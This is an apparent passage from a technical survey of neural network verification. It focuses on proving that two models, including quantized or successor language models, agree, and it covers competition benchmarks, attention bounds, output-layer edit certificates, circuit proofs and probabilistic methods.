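George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, instead include the arithmetic in the proof. TorchLean is a framework for defining, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. It can interpret the same computation graph with real numbers, intervals or 32-bit floating-point numbers. Its floating-point model specifies the basic operations bit by bit, including how they handle special values such as infinity. George and colleagues prove that each basic operation gives the exact real result, rounded, as long as the numbers stay finite and don't overflow. They extend this to expressions that combine several operations. Users can therefore specify which arithmetic a theorem about a network assumes.

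TorchLean also includes proofs that computing attention in blocks, the kind of calculation the widely used FlashAttention method does to use memory more efficiently, is equivalent to computing ordinary attention. These proofs cover the mathematical definitions, not the GPU programs that carry them out. TorchLean can call such programs, but their agreement with the definitions, including the order in which they add numbers, is an explicit assumption that engineers can test.

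Running the bit-level model is also slow. In one experiment with a small neural controller, a search for counterexamples took about 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long.

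## Language models with different weights

The method of the previous section does not work when two language models have different weights. Developers often need to compare such models after quantizing a model, fine-tuning it (training it further on a narrower set of examples), or replacing it with a successor trained from scratch. None of the tools described so far has proved that two full-size models with different weights agree on an input region, partly because of the models' size and partly because the claim is usually false.

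### The gap in scale

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) gives a good idea of what current tools can handle. Teams submit verifiers, and the organisers run them on hardware of equal cost. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the next edition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 claims. The overall winner was α,β-CROWN, the general verifier that Teuber and colleagues compared with VeryDiff. The table shows how it did on four of the benchmarks:

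| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Claims α,β-CROWN settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 each | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

VGG-16 has more parameters than the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million, so a large number of parameters doesn't by itself make verification infeasible. But some of the VGG-16 claims let only one pixel vary, which presumably leaves most neurons stable. Another benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer layers, but only five inputs vary.

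The two vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers and three attention heads per layer, and they classify only about 60 percent of their test images correctly. Each claim lets every pixel change by 1/255 of its range. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims. However, the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. ACT also received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks.

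One benchmark involves language, but the proof does not cover the language model. That model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifiers check only a classifier with 128 hidden neurons that takes 30 numbers per sentence as input.

The equivalence benchmarks in earlier sections are also small. Paulsen and colleagues' largest network had 4,096 hidden neurons, and most of the others had a few hundred. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, nearly 5,000 times as many as VGG-16 and about nine million times as many as the vision transformers.

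VNN-LIB 2.0, the competition's new format for writing claims, allows a claim to refer to several networks, so researchers can now submit equivalence problems to general verifiers without first building a product network.

### Unstable neurons, attention and missing counterparts

The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers with 3,072 hidden neurons each. It computes all of them for every token, so a full window of 1,024 tokens involves about 38 million neuron values, roughly 126,000 times as many as in an ACAS Xu network. On a single fixed prompt, every neuron has one value, and we can compare two models by running both. Verification becomes difficult when the region contains too many prompts to run. For example, if one token may be any of 50,257, a box around all their vectors probably makes most later neurons unstable. GPT-2's neurons use a smooth function instead of ReLU, but their bounds widen in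 a similar way.

The number of unstable neurons affects how hard a network is to verify, even if the function it computes stays the same. Relusplitter, a program that generated one of the 2026 benchmarks, rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons to make verification harder.

Attention adds a different difficulty because it multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose an entry q of a query lies in [1, 3] and the matching entry k of a key lies in [2, 4]. Since (q − 1)(k − 2) and (3 − q)(4 − k) can't be negative, we get two linear lower bounds on the product:

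qk ≥ 2q + k − 2 and qk ≥ 4q + 3k − 12.

The product has two similar upper bounds. At q = 2 and k = 3, the product is 6, but the linear bounds allow values from 5 to 7. A GPT-2 attention score adds 64 such products and divides the sum by 8. If each product may be off by 1, the score may be off by 8, and the exponential that softmax takes of it may be off by a factor of about 3,000.

Any weighted average of the two lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so a tool can choose the weights that suit a particular claim. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents two methods. The first interpolates between known linear bounds in this way. The second encloses the product between two quadratic functions and uses their tangents as linear bounds. Both gave better results than the previous best method, which was already optimal by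 one measure of the average gap. They proved many robustness claims that existing methods could not, and their advantage in tightness grew with network depth. The methods apply to single transformers, but an equivalence tool could build on them.

The add-and-subtract step from differential verification also works for products:

q₁k₁ − q₂k₂ = q₁(k₁ − k₂) + (q₁ − q₂)k₂.

If the entries lie in the same ranges as before and differ by at most 0.01 between the models, each product differs by at most 0.07. The attention score then differs by at most 0.56, which is much less than 8. But a difference of 0.56 can still change an exponential by a factor of 1.75, and later layers can magnify the change.

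Layer normalization loosens the bounds further. It subtracts the average of a list of numbers from each number and divides the result by the list's standard deviation. Suppose that, after the subtraction, one number always equals the standard deviation, and both range over [1, 2]. Their ratio is always 1, but a tool that bounds them separately gets [0.5, 2]. The vision-transformer benchmark avoids this problem by replacing layer normalization with batch normalization, which is linear after training because it then uses fixed constants.

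Differential verification also needs each neuron to have a counterpart in the other model. Quantized models keep this pairing, and fine-tuned models usually do too, though the method helps less as the weights grow more different. A successor trained from scratch starts from different random weights, so its neurons usually have nothing to do with those in the same positions in the old model. The number of layers may differ too, which Teuber and colleagues' method doesn't allow. A product network still works in principle, but with much looser bounds. If the two models divide text into different tokens, we also have to redefine agreement, because "the same next token" no longer has a clear meaning.

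### When the two models really do differ

Suppose a developer trains a successor because the old model answers some question wrongly, and the new model answers it correctly. The two models are then not top-label equivalent on any region that contains this question. Tighter bounds and faster computers can't make equivalence provable there, because it is false. A perfect verifier would return a counterexample, possibly that same question.

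Developers usually want a quantized model to behave exactly like the original, but small changes are common. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, changed only the precision of GPT-2's cache, which stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. They compared predictions at 16 steps in each of 64 passages. Using 8 bits instead of 16 cut cache memory by 47 percent and barely changed the average loss (3.2135 instead of 3.2137), but 8 of the 1,024 predictions differed. With 4 bits, 160 differed. Any one of these differences disproves top-label equivalence on a region that contains the passage.

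Such differences add up over a long answer. If two models chose the same token with probability 0.9922 at each step, independently of earlier steps, they would write identical 100-token answers only about 46 percent of the time.

A strict verdict also doesn't show how often two models differ, which a developer would want to know. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) gives the example of two compressed networks that both fail epsilon-equivalence, although one deviates on 0.5 percent of inputs and the other on 10 percent.

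A useful claim therefore has to cover a smaller region, allow a larger tolerance, or bound how often the models disagree. For a successor model, we might try to prove agreement everywhere except on the topics the new training was meant to change. But we would have to define those topics formally, and "questions about tax law" is no easier to define than "pictures of a dog".

### Edits to an output layer

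Eamaz and Soltanalian prove exact agreement between models whose weights differ in a restricted way. In one experiment, each weight in GPT-2's output layer is +1 or −1, multiplied by a common scale. They look for weights whose signs can flip, in any combination, without changing the predicted token on any text in a fixed list.

The output layer computes token k's score, before scaling, as the dot product of row k of the weights with a vector φ from the earlier layers. Flipping the sign of weight j in this row changes the score by 2|φⱼ|. Let vⱼ be the largest value of |φⱼ| on any listed text, and let Lₖ be the sum of 2vⱼ over all the weights in row k that may flip. If the top token w leads token k by m, this lead survives every combination of flips as long as

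L_w + Lₖ < m.

For example, suppose three weights in the winner's row and two in the rival's row may flip, and the matching entries of φ never exceed 0.3 in size. Each flip changes a score by at most 0.6, so the five flips reduce the lead by at most 3.0, and a lead of 3.1 is enough to keep the winner ahead. The condition must hold for every text and every rival token, but two rows without flippable weights don't need to be checked against each other.

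Eamaz and Soltanalian found 50,623 weights that can flip in this way. All 2⁵⁰⁶²³ resulting models make the same predictions as the unedited one on 23,735 listed texts. The method works at this scale because the earlier layers don't change and the scores are linear in the edited weights, so it doesn't have to propagate bounds through attention.

The proof covers only the listed texts, and it compares edited models with the unedited quantized model. It doesn't show that quantizing GPT-2 preserved its predictions, because quantizing the earlier layers would change φ too. The edits can also interact with other changes, such as a different cache format. Only 38,783 of the 50,623 weights remained safe to flip in all five cache formats that Eamaz and Soltanalian tested.

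For larger models, they combined this argument with sampling to cover new texts. In OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, they selected 27,550 output weights and checked them on 8,192 new passages, 4 of which failed. They concluded, with about 98 percent confidence, that the probability that any permitted combination of edits changes a required prediction on a new text is at most 0.217 percent. For SmolLM2-1.7B, with 21,874 weights and longer passages, the corresponding limit is 0.121 percent. Both figures are for an 8-bit cache. The argument about margins covers all permitted combinations of edits, but the claim about new texts is statistical and assumes that those texts come from the same source as the sample.

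### Circuits that match a short program

A circuit is a part of a model that carries out a particular task. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses an SMT solver to prove that a circuit makes the same choices as a short program, even though the two have no corresponding neurons. In one task, the circuit has to close a quotation with a single or double mark, depending on how it opened. The equivalence claim compares only the scores of those two marks, not those of the rest of the vocabulary.

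Somani could directly encode circuits from a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary. The solver verified one circuit for quotation marks and one for brackets, each on all 128 possible inputs for its task. Direct encoding was intractable at GPT-2's scale because attention multiplies so many variables together.

Somani also found that small circuits in the larger model were nearly, but not exactly, right. Two successive bracket circuits were correct on all the prompts used to select them, but on fresh prompts they got 247 of 256 and 255 of 256 right. A later circuit for quotation marks got 511 of 512 right. The only bracket circuit that passed a fresh test without a mistake used all 144 of the model's attention heads.

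Somani therefore built a circuit that would be easy to verify. Somani started with a model of GPT-2's size that used piecewise-linear activations and sparsemax, a piecewise-linear alternative to softmax. Removing layer normalization raised its loss by only 0.0087. Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs that choose which tokens to read, and retrained only the weights that carry information into and out of them. The final circuit needed only one of the two programs and had three connections.

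The solver proved that this circuit makes the right choice on 1,280 listed prompts. Running the circuit on each prompt would show the same up to rounding, but the solver also proved that the choice stays the same if each number in the circuit's final internal vector changes by any amount up to 0.01. All the checks together took 67 seconds. Somani also reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

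A proof about a circuit doesn't establish what the whole model does. In tests, the complete model chose correctly on all 1,280 prompts. With both programs switched off, it still chose correctly on 1,256, because other parts of the model could do the same task.

Somani's approach suggests a way to compare a model with a successor. If both models match the same program on some set of prompts, they agree on those prompts, even if their weights have nothing in common. But this works only for behaviour that someone can write as a program, and Somani had to rebuild part of the model to get a small circuit that matched exactly.

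### Agreement on most of a region

SimCert, a tool by Li and colleagues, certifies that two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a fraction γ of the input region's volume. Given one input, it can also search for the largest surrounding box in which the outputs for a random input differ by at most ε with probability at least γ.

Like ReluDiff, SimCert first bounds the difference between the networks layer by layer. If pruning has removed a neuron, SimCert fills the gap with zeros, as VeryDiff does. This gives two linear functions of the input that bound the difference from below and above. SimCert then uses Bernstein's inequality, which accounts for the variance, to bound how often these functions can exceed the tolerance. Earlier methods used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of possible values and is looser when most values are close to the average.

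In Li and colleagues' example, x is uniform on [−1, 1] and the difference between the networks' outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. With ε = 0.5, a strict proof fails because the lower bound reaches −0.54. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees agreement with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's raises this to 0.236. The linear bounds imply a much higher figure of at least 0.778, because the upper bound never exceeds 0.43 and the lower bound is below −0.5 only for x < −0.556. We can calculate this directly with one input, but the exact calculation is harder with many inputs, and the inequalities take less computation.

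Li and colleagues tested SimCert on ACAS Xu, MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a set of small colour photographs) and report larger certified boxes than earlier methods gave. For language models, ordinary sampling is an alternative to this kind of certificate. If two models of any size agree on about 3,000 random prompts, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence that they disagree on less than 0.1 percent of prompts from the same source. SimCert removes the risk of an unlucky sample, but it needs bounds through the whole network, which current tools do not provide for large transformers. Volume is also a poor measure for text, since users' prompts are not spread evenly over a box.

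### Probabilities of whole outputs

Language models often choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so comparing only the top token can miss differences in behaviour. Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, calculate how likely a model is to produce an output with a given property. Their main example is a four-layer GPT-2 that plans the steps for manufacturing a part, with a vocabulary of 53 tokens and only 7,840 possible part descriptions.

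For each input, their program builds a tree of possible outputs. It follows every token with a probability of at least 0.5 percent and drops any branch whose total probability falls below 0.01 percent. Suppose the completed outputs that satisfy the property have a total probability of 0.90, and the dropped branches have a total probability of 0.04. The true probability of satisfying the property is then between 0.90 and 0.94.

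This revealed that one version of the planner, which got every test input right when it always chose the most likely token, gave a total probability of more than 9 percent to other outputs. It could produce those outputs if it chose tokens at random.

Spieker and colleagues analyse one model at a time, and their guarantees cover only the inputs for which they built a tree. We could compare two models by calculating a probability interval for each on the same inputs. If one produces an invalid plan with probability between 0.01 and 0.03, and the other with probability between 0.02 and 0.05, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.04. The models don't need corresponding neurons or similar weights for this comparison, and we don't need to compute bounds through their attention layers.

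The method depends on the model being fairly certain about each token. If two tokens were equally likely at every step, every branch would fall below the 0.01 percent limit after 14 tokens, and the program would drop them all, leaving an interval from 0 to 1. Lowering the limit would allow only a few more tokens, because the number of branches doubles with each one. The method therefore seems poorly suited to open-ended text and more promising for short, structured outputs.

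### Whether AI-written proofs could close the gap

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. By comparison, verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took experts 20 person-years. One might hope for a similar change in neural network verification.

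AI has already made verifiers easier to write. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to create Vibecheck in two months. It came second in VNN-COMP 2026, settling 3,108 of the 3,373 claims in the main track, compared with 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and received no penalties for wrong answers. But Vibecheck mostly combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programs. It proved 111 of the 200 claims about vision transformers, fewer than α,β-CROWN, so it hasn't extended the range of networks that tools can handle.

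An AI-written verifier also offers less assurance than an AI-written proof, because a verifier that only reports "proved" may contain a bug, while a proof checker can confirm a formal proof no matter who wrote it. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require tools to supply a checkable proof whenever they report that no counterexample exists.

If two models differ on the region, no proof search can show that they agree. AI could help find a counterexample, which may be valuable in itself. With some of the software libraries, Claude first fixed bugs in the code, which made the claims true. The equivalent for neural networks would be to change the second model until it agrees with the first. That makes sense if the second model is a quantized version of the first, but if it is a successor, the change would undo its improvements.

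Better proof search would help most with claims that have short proofs current tools don't find. An AI system might discover tighter bounds for attention, or a way to match the neurons of two models. Programmers usually have a reason to believe that their code works, and a proof can often follow that reason. Training produces no such explanation, so an AI system would have to find one in the weights.

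Unless NP equals coNP, some true claims about ReLU networks have no short proof, and better search can't help with those. But small networks of the kind used in the hardness proofs are easy to verify. One VNN-COMP benchmark consists of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools settled every one. Nobody knows whether true claims about trained language models tend to have short proofs.
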